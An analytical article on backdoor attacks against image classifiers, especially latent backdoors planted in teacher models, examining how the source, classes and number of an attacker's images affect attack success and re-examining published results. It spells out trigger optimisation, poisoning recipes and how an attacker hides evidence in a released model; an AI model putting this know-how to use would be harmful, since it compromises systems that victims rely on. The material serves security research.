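# Backdoor attacks when the attacker's data differs from the victim's: ideal and practical scenarios

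## What a backdoor attacker needs data for

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model so that it behaves normally until a pattern chosen by the attacker appears in the input. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Suppose a carmaker uses such a classifier to recognise road signs, and an attacker wants it to return "stop" for any sign that carries a small square sticker. The sticker is the trigger, and "stop" is the target class, the label that the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) describe the danger of self-driving cars mistaking a speed-limit sign for a stop sign and halting abruptly in the middle of the road.

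The carmaker is the victim, and the images it trains the classifier on are the victim data. The attacker also needs images. An employee may have a copy of the training set, but an outsider may have to photograph stop signs with a phone.

### How a classifier learns, and what a backdoor adds

An image classifier receives each image as a grid of numbers. A deep neural network passes those numbers through a series of layers, each of which combines the previous layer's outputs using adjustable weights. The last layer gives a probability for every label, and the classifier picks the most probable one. To train the network, a developer supplies images with their correct labels, and an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from those labels.

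The outputs of the layers in between are the network's internal features, which engineers do not design. According to LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), the first layer of a typical network responds to edges, the second to small arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of objects and then whole objects. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) points out that early features are much the same across tasks, while the last ones are specific to the network's task.

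Training favours any pattern that lowers the loss. A red octagon is a good clue to the label "stop", but if a yellow square appears with that label often enough, the network can learn to use the square too. A backdoor is an association of this kind that someone has planted on purpose.

Researchers judge the result by two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, untriggered test images that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images that it assigns to the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, leave out test images that belong to the target class anyway, so that the rate is

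Pr[ f(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t ],

where f is the model, T the operation that adds the trigger, t the target class and y the true label of image x. A more recent survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, gives a formula without that exclusion. With ten equally common classes, a trigger that did nothing would then score close to 10% instead of close to zero, which matters when a reported rate is low. The victim can measure clean accuracy at any time. Measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger, and only the attacker has it.

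### Two ways in

One way to plant a backdoor is to alter the training set. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) copied randomly selected training images, added a trigger to the copies, gave these poisoned images a label of their choice and trained the network on the enlarged set. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists this as the first backdoor poisoning attack. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) write the resulting loss as a sum over the clean images plus a sum over the poisoned ones. An ordinary training algorithm reduces both together, so the network learns the real task and the backdoor in the same run.

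Gu and colleagues began with handwritten digits and a trigger of one bright pixel in a corner. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of triggered images. They then used 8,612 photographs of American road signs, with a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note. Each trigger made the network label more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, the reverse of the carmaker example. Average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a model without a backdoor.

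The attacker in *BadNets* was powerful because it was the company to which the victim had outsourced all of the training. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) studied a weaker attacker, who adds a few images to the training set but never touches the learning system. This kind of attacker is still standard. In *SCR* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned images, the adversary is a malicious contributor who can alter some of the images in a contribution, and sometimes their labels, but has no control over training. When Turner and colleagues repeated the *BadNets* attack on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, 75 poisoned images were enough to plant a working backdoor.

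Those images carry false labels, which makes this a dirty-label attack. A yield sign with a sticker on it enters the training set as "stop", and anyone who looks at it will see the mistake. In a clean-label attack every poisoned image has a label that looks correct, so the attacker puts stickers on pictures of real stop signs. Turner and colleagues found that adding the trigger alone rarely worked. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the target class's images, the attack passed a 50% success rate on only one of the ten classes, because the network could recognise the pictures by their content without relying on the trigger. They then distorted each picture slightly before adding the trigger, which made its content harder to recognise while a person would still accept the label. With 75 such pictures the attack passed 50% on half the classes. NIST regards clean-label attacks as the more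 realistic kind, though they typically need more poisoned images. A clean-label attacker also needs pictures of stop signs, whereas a dirty-label attacker can use pictures of any other sign.

The attacker's other route is through a model that has already been trained. Few organisations train a large network from scratch. They download one and adapt it, which is called transfer learning. The released model is the teacher, and the model the victim makes from it is the student. The victim copies the teacher's layers, replaces the last one with a new layer for the new labels, and trains on a small set of local images. Often the victim keeps the early layers frozen, meaning unchanged, because retraining many weights on few images tends to make the network memorise its examples. Yao and colleagues note that tutorials from Google and Facebook suggested retraining only the last layer.

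An attacker who releases a backdoored teacher model can therefore compromise student models that others later train from it. Gu and colleagues tested this by adapting their backdoored model of American traffic signs to Swedish signs, keeping the early layers frozen and training on clean Swedish images. The student's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a student trained from a clean teacher. The backdoor still caused errors after the transfer, but it was weaker and did not direct them to a chosen label. The latent backdoor of Yao and colleagues does, by tying the trigger to the features that the target class produces in the frozen layers.

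### Four kinds of attacker data

Target data are the attacker's clean images of the target class, here pictures of stop signs. The attacker uses them to learn which features a model computes for a stop sign, so that a trigger can imitate those features. Target data match the victim data if they come from the same collection as the carmaker's stop signs, and differ if, for example, the attacker photographed a sign on a nearby corner. Some attackers don't need target data. In the dirty-label recipe, the attacker only has to apply the false label "stop", because the model learns what stop signs look like from the victim's own images.

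Auxiliary data are images of other classes. The attacker uses them to design a trigger that works on many different images, or to train a substitute for a victim's model that the attacker cannot see. For a carmaker that trains on American signs, the other signs in its own collection would be a full match. German signs would be a mismatch, and animal photographs would be a much larger one.

Poisoned images, by contrast, end up inside the victim's training set, so they are compared with the clean images around them. In *BadNets* they matched as closely as possible because the attacker copied the victim's images and pasted a sticker on them. Many current attacks still assume access to the victim's images. In *IU* (2026) the attacker can change any image or label in the training set but doesn't know the victim's architecture or training algorithm. *Diversity Matters* (2026) calls its attacker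 "black-box", though this attacker also has the complete clean training set. In such a threat model (the statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do), "black-box" means that the attacker doesn't know the model, and it doesn't specify what data the attacker has. A contributor who has only phone pictures is worse off, because the pictures may stand out to someone checking the set and the network may learn to associate the sticker with "stop" only in pictures that look like the contributor's.

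Attack-time inputs are the triggered images that reach the finished model. In most experiments they are test pictures with a trigger added by software. On a real road, the attacker controls the sticker, but the car's camera takes the photograph. That photograph may closely resemble the victim's data and barely resemble the attacker's own pictures. Gu and colleagues tested this with only one photograph of one sign, though the result was encouraging for an attacker. Their poisoned images had a digital square, which they scaled to the size of each sign but could not tilt to its angle. They then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as "speed limit" with 95% confidence.

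### What "ideal" and "practical" meant in 2019

The contrast between an ideal and a practical scenario comes from Yao and colleagues. They called a scenario "ideal" when the target data "comes from the same data source of the Student training data", and gave Instagram images of the target person as an example. In the "practical" scenario the attacker collects the target data "from a totally different source", for instance by photographing the target or searching for pictures online. Both definitions concern target data and nothing else. The data behind the four "ideal" experiments make this plain:

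| Task | Target data | Victim data | Auxiliary data | Attack-time inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | MNIST, digits 5–9 | MNIST, digits 5–9 | MNIST, digits 0–4 | MNIST, digits 0–4 |
| Road signs | American signs (LISA) | American signs (LISA) | German signs (GTSRB) | German signs (GTSRB) |
| Faces | PubFig | PubFig | VGG-Face | VGG-Face |
| Irises | CASIA | CASIA, 520 people | CASIA, 480 other people | CASIA, 480 other people |

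No image appears in more than one role, but the data in the first two columns always share a source, while the auxiliary data can come from elsewhere. In the road-sign and face experiments, the auxiliary data came from another dataset, so an experiment called "ideal" could already include a mismatch. The attack-time inputs came from the auxiliary source too. Yao and colleagues also tried the trigger on the student's own test images and report the same success rate.

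The practical road-sign test replaced the American dataset's stop-sign images with smartphone photographs of a stop sign, and kept the German auxiliary data and the American victim data. With several photographs, the attack success rate was still 100%. The test relaxed the requirement on the source of the target data, but the attacker still knew the target class, expected the victim to freeze the recommended layers, and had thousands of road-sign images. The terms "ideal" and "practical" are useful for other kinds of attacker data too, but only if the writer specifies which data they describe.

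The paper was published in November 2019 as *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*. In the slides for the talk, Yao and colleagues blurred the contrast a little by putting both the number of images and their source on a single scale from "ideal" to "practical". The scale began with several target images from the victim's source, moved to one image from that source, and ended with images from elsewhere.

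### Source, classes and number

They are separate handicaps. A difference of source is a difference in camera, lighting, resolution or compression. A phone photograph and a dashcam frame of the same stop sign differ only in source. A difference of classes is a difference in what the images show. In the digit experiment in the table, only the classes differed, because every image came from MNIST but the attacker's auxiliary digits were ones the student never had to recognise. An attacker with a single stop-sign picture from the carmaker's own collection has neither problem, but has too few images.

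*Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) makes similar distinctions for poisoned images, separating number-constrained, class-constrained and domain-constrained attackers. A domain here is one of several distributions of images within a class. The victim collects images from many domains, but the domain-constrained attacker can poison only one or a few of them. In the extreme case, the test images all come from domains the attacker could not access.

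Experiments rarely change only one of these at a time. German and American road sign datasets differ in the cameras used, the design of the signs and the number of classes (43 in the German set and 17 in the American one). Turner and colleagues came closer to changing only the source of the images. In an appendix, they gave the attacker CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes and image size as the victim's CIFAR-10 but uses pictures from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The attacker used a model trained on CINIC-10 to compute the distortions for a clean-label attack, which still worked, though less well. But that model also had a different architecture from the victim's, so it is unclear how much of the loss was due to the data. The attacker also still distorted and planted images from CIFAR-10.

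## How a latent backdoor is built from pictures of its target

An ordinary backdoor connects a trigger to a label. This is of little use in a teacher model, which usually has no label for the target class yet and will lose its last layer anyway. The latent backdoor of Yao and colleagues instead makes any input with the trigger produce nearly the same features, at one of the teacher's internal layers, as a picture of the target. This has no visible effect until a victim adds the target class. The victim then unknowingly completes the backdoor by training the student's new last layer to map those features to the target's label.

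Suppose a teacher model recognises German road signs and a carmaker will later adapt it to American ones. The attacker wants the adapted model to classify signs carrying the trigger as "stop", but never sees the carmaker's data or training. The attacker needs a clean copy of the teacher, the computing power to retrain it, some pictures of American stop signs (the target data) and a larger set of pictures of other road signs (the auxiliary data). Such targets are easy to foresee, as Yao (2020) points out in *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems*, a dissertation with a later account of the attack. Any system for American roads will include stop signs, and an attacker who wants to pass as a company's employee can find photographs of that employee on LinkedIn.

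### From a clean teacher to an infected one

The attacker first adapts the teacher to the target's task. They replace its output layer with one that has a label for the target and for each auxiliary class, then retrain the model on both sets of pictures. This step matters most when the teacher's original task is very different from the victim's. In one experiment, the teacher recognised faces and the student had to recognise irises, so the attacker first retrained the teacher on irises.

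Next comes the trigger. The attacker fixes its place and shape in advance, which in the experiments was a square in the bottom right corner covering 4% of the image. A formula describes how to stamp it on a picture:

A(x, m, Δ) = (1 − m) ∘ x + m ∘ Δ

Here x is the original image as a grid of numbers, and A(x, m, Δ) is the same image with the trigger. The mask m is a grid of the same size, with 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere. Δ is a grid of the trigger's colours, and ∘ means multiplying two grids position by position. The formula therefore gives Δ inside the square and x outside it.

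What remains is to choose the colours. Write h(x) for the features of image x at the layer where the attacker plants the backdoor, which Yao and colleagues call Kₜ. The attacker looks for the pattern

Δ* = the Δ that minimises Σₓ Σₛ D( h(A(x, m, Δ)), h(s) )

where x runs over all the attacker's images, s runs over the target data alone, and D measures how different two sets of features are. Yao and colleagues use the mean squared error for D, which is the average of the squared differences between corresponding features. The teacher's weights stay fixed during this search. The result is a small patch that already makes a yield sign or a speed-limit sign look somewhat like a stop sign to layer Kₜ, though to a person it looks like coloured noise. The search is worth the trouble: random patterns gave success rates below 20% on road signs, and Yao reports less than 5.5% for plain white, yellow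 or blue squares.

A patch that covers 4% of the picture can only do so much by itself, so the attacker now changes the teacher as well. The attacker records a single point φ that stands for the target's features at layer Kₜ, choosing the φ that minimises Σₛ D(φ, h(s)). Training then adjusts the weights, step by step, to reduce

J(θ; x, y) = ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ · D( h(A(x, m, Δ*)), φ )

for every image x in the attacker's two sets and its true label y. The symbol θ stands for all the model's weights, on which both F and h depend. F(x) is the model's final output, and ℓ is the ordinary training loss, which keeps the model accurate on clean pictures. The other term is the distance between the features of the triggered image and the target's point. The number λ sets how much weight that distance gets against accuracy.

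The attacker then puts back the teacher's original output layer to hide the evidence. The model's labels again include only German signs, so a check that goes through them one by one will miss the target. But the old output layer no longer exactly fits the altered layers beneath it. In the dissertation's version, the attacker can retrain this one layer before release, which restores the teacher's accuracy and leaves layer Kₜ unchanged.

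Last, the attacker publishes the model with instructions to freeze a certain number of layers, which must be at least Kₜ. If the backdoor is planted in an early layer, a victim who freezes fewer layers than advised may still freeze enough to preserve it. But early layers have so many outputs (about 25,000 in the face model) that the training often failed to converge. The earliest layers that worked well were the third of four for digits, the sixth of eight for road signs, and the fourteenth of sixteen for faces and irises.

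After this, the attacker only has to wait. In their conference slides, Yao and colleagues describe a hypothetical doctoral student who plants a backdoor for her adviser's face in a public model because her department plans to install face recognition. Five years later, she uses it to approve her own thesis. The victim's label doesn't have to match the attacker's. Yao notes that a backdoor aimed at Elon Musk works whether the student model's label is "Musk" or "Tesla Founder", as long as the class contains pictures of him.

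### What the target pictures decide

The target data enter this procedure in three places. They are training examples with the label "stop", they steer the search for the trigger, and they fix the point φ. The last two come down to the same thing. When D is the mean squared error, the φ that minimises the sum is the plain average of the target pictures' features. The search for the trigger depends on that average too, because for any features u and n target pictures

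Σₛ ‖u − h(s)‖² = n ‖u − φ‖² + Σₛ ‖h(s) − φ‖²

where ‖ ‖ is ordinary distance. The trigger has no effect on the last sum, so choosing colours that bring triggered images close to every target picture is the same as choosing colours that bring them close to the average. However many stop signs the attacker photographs, their influence on where triggered inputs go passes through one point.

The student learns the "stop" class from the victim's pictures. Its frozen layers map these to a cluster of feature vectors, and its new layers learn a boundary around that cluster. The attacker fixed φ before the student existed, using other pictures. In the ideal scenario, both sets of pictures come from the same source, so φ estimates the centre of the victim's cluster from a small sample. In the practical scenario, they come from different sources, so φ estimates the centre of a different cluster.

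This gives a rough way to separate the effect of source from the effect of number. Suppose the attacker's pictures are independent draws from their own source, with a spread σ² around that source's centre, and that a gap b separates this centre from the victim's. The expected squared distance between φ and the victim's centre is then

‖b‖² + σ²/n

Adding pictures shrinks the second term but not the first. Ten photographs of the same sign, taken with the same phone on the same afternoon, are not independent draws, so they shrink the second term more slowly than the formula suggests.

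### An example with two features

Real feature vectors are long (4,096 numbers at the layer used in the face model), but two numbers are enough to show the effect of a gap. Suppose the carmaker's stop signs have an average feature vector of (6, 2) and its speed-limit signs have an average of (0, 2). A simple student model with just these two classes puts its boundary halfway between the averages, so it returns "stop" whenever the first number is above 3.

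The attacker has three phone photographs of a stop sign, with features (5.5, 3), (4, 5) and (2.5, 4). Their average is (4, 4), about 2.8 away from the carmaker's average. It is still on the "stop" side by a margin of 1, so an input with exactly those features gets the label "stop". The attack works even though the attacker's average is quite far from the carmaker's.

However, triggered inputs do not all land exactly on φ. Suppose their first number follows a bell curve centered on φ's first number, with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the share of triggered inputs that would fall on the "stop" side for four invented sets of target pictures.

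| Target pictures | Average (φ) | Distance from the carmaker's average | Margin on the "stop" side | Triggered inputs labelled "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the carmaker's own source | (6, 2) | 0 | 3 | 99.9% |
| Three phone photographs | (4, 4) | 2.8 | 1 | 84% |
| Phone photographs with a strong colour cast | (6, 7) | 5.0 | 3 | 99.9% |
| Blurred phone photographs | (2.5, 2) | 3.5 | −0.5 | 31% |

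The pictures with the colour cast differ most from the carmaker's, but they don't weaken the attack because the student is insensitive to that difference. The blurred pictures differ less, yet they make the attack fail because blur happens to move a stop sign towards the speed-limit signs. A gap between the sources may therefore use up some, all or none of the margin, depending on whether it points towards the boundary.

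The example also shows that the success of an attack built from one picture depends on which picture the attacker has. An attacker with only the picture at (5.5, 3) would do better than with all three, while an attacker with only the one at (2.5, 4) would mostly fail. Yao and colleagues found that attacks using a single target image were less successful on average, which they attribute to the difficulty of extracting the class's features accurately from one picture.

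*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) measured such gaps in real networks for two collections of aerial photographs, RESISC and UC Merced, which share some classes, such as parking lots. The average feature vectors of the two collections were 0.238 apart, compared with 0.038 for two halves of RESISC. Class by class, the distance was 0.454 between the collections and 0.168 within RESISC. So a change of source moves the features of a class much further than chance does. An attacker can't tell from these distances whether φ would cross a boundary, since that depends on the direction of the gap and on how far apart the classes are.

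There is some reason to expect wide margins if the student retrains only its last layer. That layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the largest, so the region for "stop" usually stretches far beyond the place where real stop signs fall. The survey *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019) describes an attack that exploits this and needs no picture of the target, since many different sets of features give the same output as the target's own. It also reports that a more sophisticated classifier, which takes the distribution of the features into account, can stop that attack. A student with such a classifier would probably also be harder to fool with a φ built from foreign pictures, because it could detect that the point lies outside the usual distribution.

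### Does the lemma hold?

Yao and colleagues support their design with a lemma. If the victim freezes at least the first Kₜ layers and the target is one of the student's labels, then "with a high probability" the latent backdoor becomes a live one. They prove this by noting that the frozen layers do not change, so clean target pictures and triggered pictures still produce very similar outputs at layer Kₜ. The later layers receive only these outputs, so the final results are also similar, however the victim trains those layers. If the student classifies accurately, then "with the same probability" it will assign triggered inputs to the target class.

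The latent backdoor depends on the victim keeping some layers frozen. When Jin and colleagues let the victim retrain every layer, the backdoor's success rate on aerial photographs was only about 2%.

Similar features do not guarantee the same label. An earlier paper from the same group, *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018), used the same idea to fool students of clean teachers by altering one input image at a time. Wang and colleagues state that if two images produce identical outputs at the last frozen layer, the student must give them the same label, whatever its later layers do, but that a perfect match is hard to reach in practice because the attacker may change the image only a little. The latent attacker can also change the teacher's weights, which helps, but has to make one trigger work on every image. The features end up close but not identical,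 and two close points can still lie on opposite sides of a boundary. To make the argument sound, the lemma would need a condition it does not include, a margin like the one in the example: φ lies on the target's side, and the triggered input lands nearer to φ than the closest boundary does.

The student's accuracy does not give the missing probability either. Accuracy measures how often the student is right across a set of clean pictures, whereas the attack depends on what the student does around one point. In the paper's results, the attack's success rate was above the student's accuracy in one case and below it in another. On road signs, the student was 85.6% accurate and the attack succeeded every time. On digits, with a single target image, the student was 97.5% accurate and the attack succeeded 46.6% of the time. These accuracies cover all classes, and accuracy on the target class alone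 could differ, but on digits it could hardly be low enough to match the attack's success rate.

The phrase "clean target samples" covers two different sets of pictures. The attacker trains the teacher so that triggered images resemble the attacker's own samples, while the proof relies on the student's accuracy on the victim's samples. The two sets are interchangeable in the ideal scenario, apart from sampling variation, but in the practical scenario the proof also requires the assumption that the student classifies the attacker's pictures correctly.

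When a student retrains only the last layer, the region for each class is convex, which means that the average of any points inside it is also inside it. So if the student would label every one of the attacker's phone photographs "stop", their average, φ, must also fall on the "stop" side. The average can fall there even if some of the photographs don't, as in the example, where the photograph at (2.5, 4) is on the wrong side. Students that retrain two layers, as in the road-sign and face experiments, can have curved boundaries, so for them the average is likely to fall on the target's side but isn't guaranteed to.

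*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) in effect tests this directly. Its attack also changes a pre-trained model so that triggered images produce the features of a reference picture, and the victim then trains a classifier on top of the unchanged features. The test used three pictures of trucks from the internet, each as the only reference. The victim's data came from STL10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes. With the first picture, which the victim's classifier correctly recognised as a truck, the attack succeeded on 99.73% of triggered images. The classifier misclassified the other two pictures, and their success rates were 11.64% and 0.23%. These rates include real trucks, and a clean model already assigned 10.38% of triggered images to "truck", so the second picture had almost no effect. The third probably caused the classifier to assign even real trucks to another class.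 With all three pictures together, the rate was 99.24%.

All three truck pictures came from the web rather than the victim's collection, so each was a "practical" reference by the 2019 definition. The attack's success depended on whether the victim's classifier could recognise the picture. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that similar features alone do not guarantee the target class, and their training objective includes a term that keeps the reference picture's features close to what the clean model would produce. Without that term, the success rate fell from 99.73% to 59.15%. An attacker usually can't check whether the real victim's classifier will recognise the picture, because that classifier doesn't exist yet when the infected model is released. But the better a student model recognises pictures from unfamiliar cameras, as its owner wants, the more likely it is to recognise the attacker's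 photographs too.

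## The ideal and practical tests compared

Yao and colleagues attacked seven student models, four in the ideal scenario and three in the practical one, running each attack with several target pictures and again with only one. The practical success rates are nearly as high as the ideal ones, which suggests that the source of the target data hardly matters. But most of the paired tests also differ in other ways, and some of those differences favoured the practical attacker.

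### Seven students

In the ideal tests, Yao and colleagues picked a target class at random from the victim's dataset, gave some of its pictures to the attacker and deleted them from the student's training set. They deleted the pictures because, they say, the attacker should not own the same data as the victim. The teacher for faces and irises was VGG-Face, a 16-layer network trained on 2.6 million pictures of about 2,600 people.

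The practical road-sign test uses phone photographs of stop signs. In the iris test, the attacker wants to get into a company's building, so they crop the irises from headshots of an employee found on Google. The victim trains on pictures that eight volunteers took of their own eyes with their phones. In the face test, the attacker collects low-resolution headshots of politicians from Google, hoping that one of them will become president. The victim, an imagined White House team, trains on frames from high-resolution YouTube videos of members of Congress.

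The table gives attack success rates, with the student's clean accuracy in brackets.

| Test | Target data | Victim data | Student classes | Several target images | One target image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ideal | 45 from MNIST | 30,000 from MNIST | 5 | 96.6% (97.3%) | 46.6% (97.5%) |
| Road signs, ideal | 50 from LISA | 3,650 from LISA | 17 | 100% (85.6%) | 70.1% (83.6%) |
| Road signs, practical | 10 or 16 phone photographs | LISA | 17 | 100% (88.8%) | 67.1% (87.4%) |
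| Faces, ideal | 45 from PubFig | 6,000 from PubFig | 65 | 100% (91.8%) | 92.4% (90.2%) |
| Faces, practical | 10 Google headshots | 1,700 YouTube frames | 13 | 99.8% (97.1%) | 90.0% (96.7%) |
| Irises, ideal | 3 from CASIA | 8,000 from CASIA | 520 | 100% (90.8%) | 78.6% (91.1%) |
| Irises, practical | 5 crops from Google headshots | 160 phone photographs | 8 | 90.8% (96.2%) | 77.1% (97.7%) |

The single-image figures are averages. In the ideal tests, they cover 20 runs per task, or 16 for irises because CASIA has only 16 pictures of each person.

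For the ideal tests, Yao and colleagues also trained students from clean teachers. Those students scored 96.0% on digits, 84.7% on road signs and 90.4% on irises, slightly less than the students of infected teachers in the multi-image tests. On faces, however, the clean teacher's student scored 97.4% and the infected teacher's student 91.8%, so the backdoor roughly tripled the errors. A victim who tried both teachers would have had a reason to prefer the clean one. Planting the backdoor one layer later raised accuracy with the infected teacher to 94.0%. The paper gives no clean-teacher accuracy for the practical tests, so readers cannot tell whether the backdoor also lowered accuracy on politicians, which was 97.1%.

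### Road signs, the closest pair

Only the two road-sign tests used the same student dataset, 17 classes and German auxiliary data. Both attacks succeeded every time when they used several target pictures.

Two tests can both give scores of 100% even if the attack is less robust in one of them. The ideal test used 340 triggered images. If none of them fails, the true failure rate for that student is probably below 0.9%, so any loss in the success rate must be small. But the margin between triggered inputs and the student's boundary could have shrunk a good deal. Suppose that triggered inputs follow a bell curve, as in the two-feature example, with their centre five standard deviations inside the target's region. If a change of source cut that margin to three, about one triggered image in 740 would fail, and a test with 340 images would more likely than not show no failures. The loss would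 appear only when something else, such as a poor camera or a differently trained student, reduced the margin further.

The single-image results are more informative because they are well below 100%. Using phone photographs lowered the attacker's success rate by three percentage points, from 70.1% to 67.1%. This is the paper's best evidence on the effect of image source, although it is weak.

The small number of runs makes the comparison imprecise. Yao and colleagues report averages without saying how much the individual runs varied, and the variation may have been extreme. When Jia and colleagues used three truck pictures one at a time, one succeeded almost always and the other two almost never. If every road-sign picture either worked completely or failed completely, an average of 70.1% over 20 runs would have a standard error of about 10 points. The practical average would have a standard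 error of 12 to 15 points, assuming that each phone photograph was used once. The three-point difference between the averages would then have a standard error of 16 to 18 points, so the true difference could be a loss of 30 points or a gain of 25. This is the worst case, since milder variation between pictures would give smaller errors.

Another problem is that the tests used different target classes. The practical test used the stop sign, while the ideal test used a random class that the paper does not name. Stop signs have an unusual shape and colour, which may make them easier or harder to imitate than the random class. The students' clean accuracy also rose from 85.6% to 88.8% between the two multi-image tests, although both students learned from the same dataset. The practical student may have had slightly more data, since 50 pictures did not have to be deleted for the attacker. It also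 had a different infected teacher, and training involves chance. Whatever the cause, incidental differences between the tests changed clean accuracy by about three points, as much as the supposed effect of source.

### Fewer people to tell apart

In the other two pairs, the ideal and practical tests used different recognition tasks. The ideal iris student had to distinguish 520 people and the practical one only eight. For faces, the number fell from 65 to 13. Clean accuracy was five to seven points higher in the practical tests, which is consistent with the tasks being easier, although better pictures could also have helped.

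A small number of classes also helps the attacker. A student model with eight labels divides all possible features among eight people, so each person's region tends to be large. The attacker's average φ can therefore be quite far from the features of the victim's pictures of the employee and still fall in the employee's region. With 519 other people in the model, the same φ would be more likely to fall in someone else's region.

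Lucky guesses also become more common. An iris student must give every input one of its labels, even if the eye belongs to a stranger. Suppose the backdoor works on a share s of triggered images and the rest spread evenly over k classes. The measured success rate r is then

r = s + (1 − s)/k, which gives s = (r − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

With one target picture, this correction lowers the practical iris rate from 77.1% to 73.8%, while the ideal rate stays at 78.6%. The gap between the ideal and practical rates grows from 1.5 points to 4.8 for irises, and from 2.4 to 3.1 for faces. These figures are rough because real student models do not spread their predictions evenly. They also leave out the benefit of larger regions.

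The multi-image iris test is the only one in which the practical attacker clearly did worse, scoring 90.8% against the ideal attacker's 100%. The practical attacker had five target pictures instead of three and faced an easier student. Both differences should have helped, so the rest of the set-up probably lowered the result by more than 9.2 points.

The source of the target data may not have caused all of that damage. In the ideal test, the victim's pictures and the attacker's auxiliary pictures both came from CASIA. In the practical test, the auxiliary pictures still came from CASIA but the victim's came from phones. The attacker relied on the auxiliary pictures to turn a face model into an iris model and to train the trigger, so this mismatch could have weakened the attack even with perfect target data. The headshots may also have been a particularly poor source, because an iris takes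 up very little of a portrait. The face attack's auxiliary data was mismatched in both the ideal and practical tests.

### One picture or several

The comparison between attacks using one picture and several pictures is more reliable because the student's task and the source of the target data stay the same. The table shows the drop in percentage points that each handicap caused.

| Task | One picture instead of several, ideal | One picture instead of several, practical | Foreign source, with several pictures | Foreign source, with one picture |
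|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | 29.9 | 32.9 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Faces | 7.6 | 9.8 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Irises | 21.4 | 13.7 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

For digits, which had no practical test, having only one picture reduced attack success by 50 points. In every row, both figures for the number of pictures are larger than both figures for their source. In all three tasks, an attacker with several pictures from another source also did better than one with a single picture from the victim's source. On road signs, for example, the phone photographs gave 100%, while a single picture from the victim's dataset gave 70.1% on average. An attacker who has one good picture of a target therefore has reason to look for more, even if they come from worse cameras.

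Yao and colleagues suggest that the drop from using a single picture was largest for digits because the digit model was small, and that larger models have more freedom to adjust their features to a single picture. Model size cannot be the whole explanation, because faces and irises used the same 16-layer teacher, yet the drop was 7.6 points for faces and 21.4 for irises. The layer that carried the backdoor also differed slightly between those two tasks, and the pictures differed in almost every respect.

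The iris results also fit the earlier formula for the distance between φ and the victim's centre, in which extra pictures reduce sampling error but not the gap between sources. Going from one picture to three raised the ideal rate to 100%, while going from one to five raised the practical rate only to 90.8%. A gap between sources could explain this shortfall, since more headshots would not remove it. But the mismatch in auxiliary data could also explain it, and the road-sign attack reached 100% with pictures from another source, so any gap there must have been small or harmless.

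The attacker needs few auxiliary pictures. In the ideal face test, four pictures of each of 31 people were enough for a success rate of 100%, and two of each gave 93.1%. Pictures of two people gave 83.6%, and pictures of eight were enough for 100%. For irises, pictures of 32 of the 480 available people were enough. These tests varied the amount of auxiliary data but not its source, so they don't show whether an attacker could do equally well with a few pictures from a different source.

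### Betting on several politicians

An attacker who wants to impersonate a future president does not know whom to target. Yao and colleagues therefore also planted backdoors for up to nine politicians in one teacher, each with its own trigger and ten headshots. The success rate stayed near 100% with up to three targets, then fell gradually to 60% with nine. The student's clean accuracy barely changed. According to Yao and colleagues, additional triggers make it harder for training to converge.

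Covering all nine politicians can be worthwhile even if the attack succeeds only 60% of the time. If each politician is equally likely to win, an attacker who covers only three has a one-in-three chance of including the winner, so the overall chance of success is about 33%, compared with 60% for covering all nine. If there is a clear favourite, concentrating on a few targets could be better.

The multi-target test used only headshots that differed from the victim's data. It had no ideal version for comparison, so the headshots' contribution to the decline cannot be measured. Yao and colleagues mention that ordinary backdoors show the same trend, which suggests that the number of triggers was the main cause.

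### Discrepancies between versions

The preprint describes an attacker who takes 10 pictures of a stop sign, but it then reports the result of using "all 16 images". Yao's dissertation and *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Networks in the Wild* (Li, 2023), the dissertation of the attack's second author, repeat both numbers. Which number is correct makes little difference to the multi-image result, but it affects how far one can trust the single-image average.

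The versions also differ on who had the video frames. In their slides, Yao and colleagues list pictures from "grainy YouTube videos" among the attacker's target images, and the preprint's introduction to the practical tests also mentions YouTube as a source for the attacker. But in the preprint's detailed description, the victim has high-resolution YouTube frames and the attacker has Google headshots. Both dissertations keep that description, which is probably correct because it includes the number of pictures each side had. If the slides were right, the test would show that an attacker can work with poor video. According to the detailed description, it shows that an attacker can use low-resolution portraits to imitate what a student model learns from good video.

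The preprint's conclusion is similarly confusing about the irises, because it describes the attack as using phone photographs that actually belonged to the victim. The stop-sign test is the only practical one in which the attacker photographed the target with a phone, as the phrase "noisy photos taken locally" suggests. In the other two, the attacker found pictures on the web.

The road-sign example also changed. In the preprint, a sticker on a speed-limit sign makes a car stop abruptly, whereas in the dissertations, a sticker on a stop sign makes a car read it as a speed limit and drive into an intersection. Both dissertations still describe an attacker who collects pictures of stop signs, but the new attack would need pictures of speed-limit signs.

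### What the practical tests left easy

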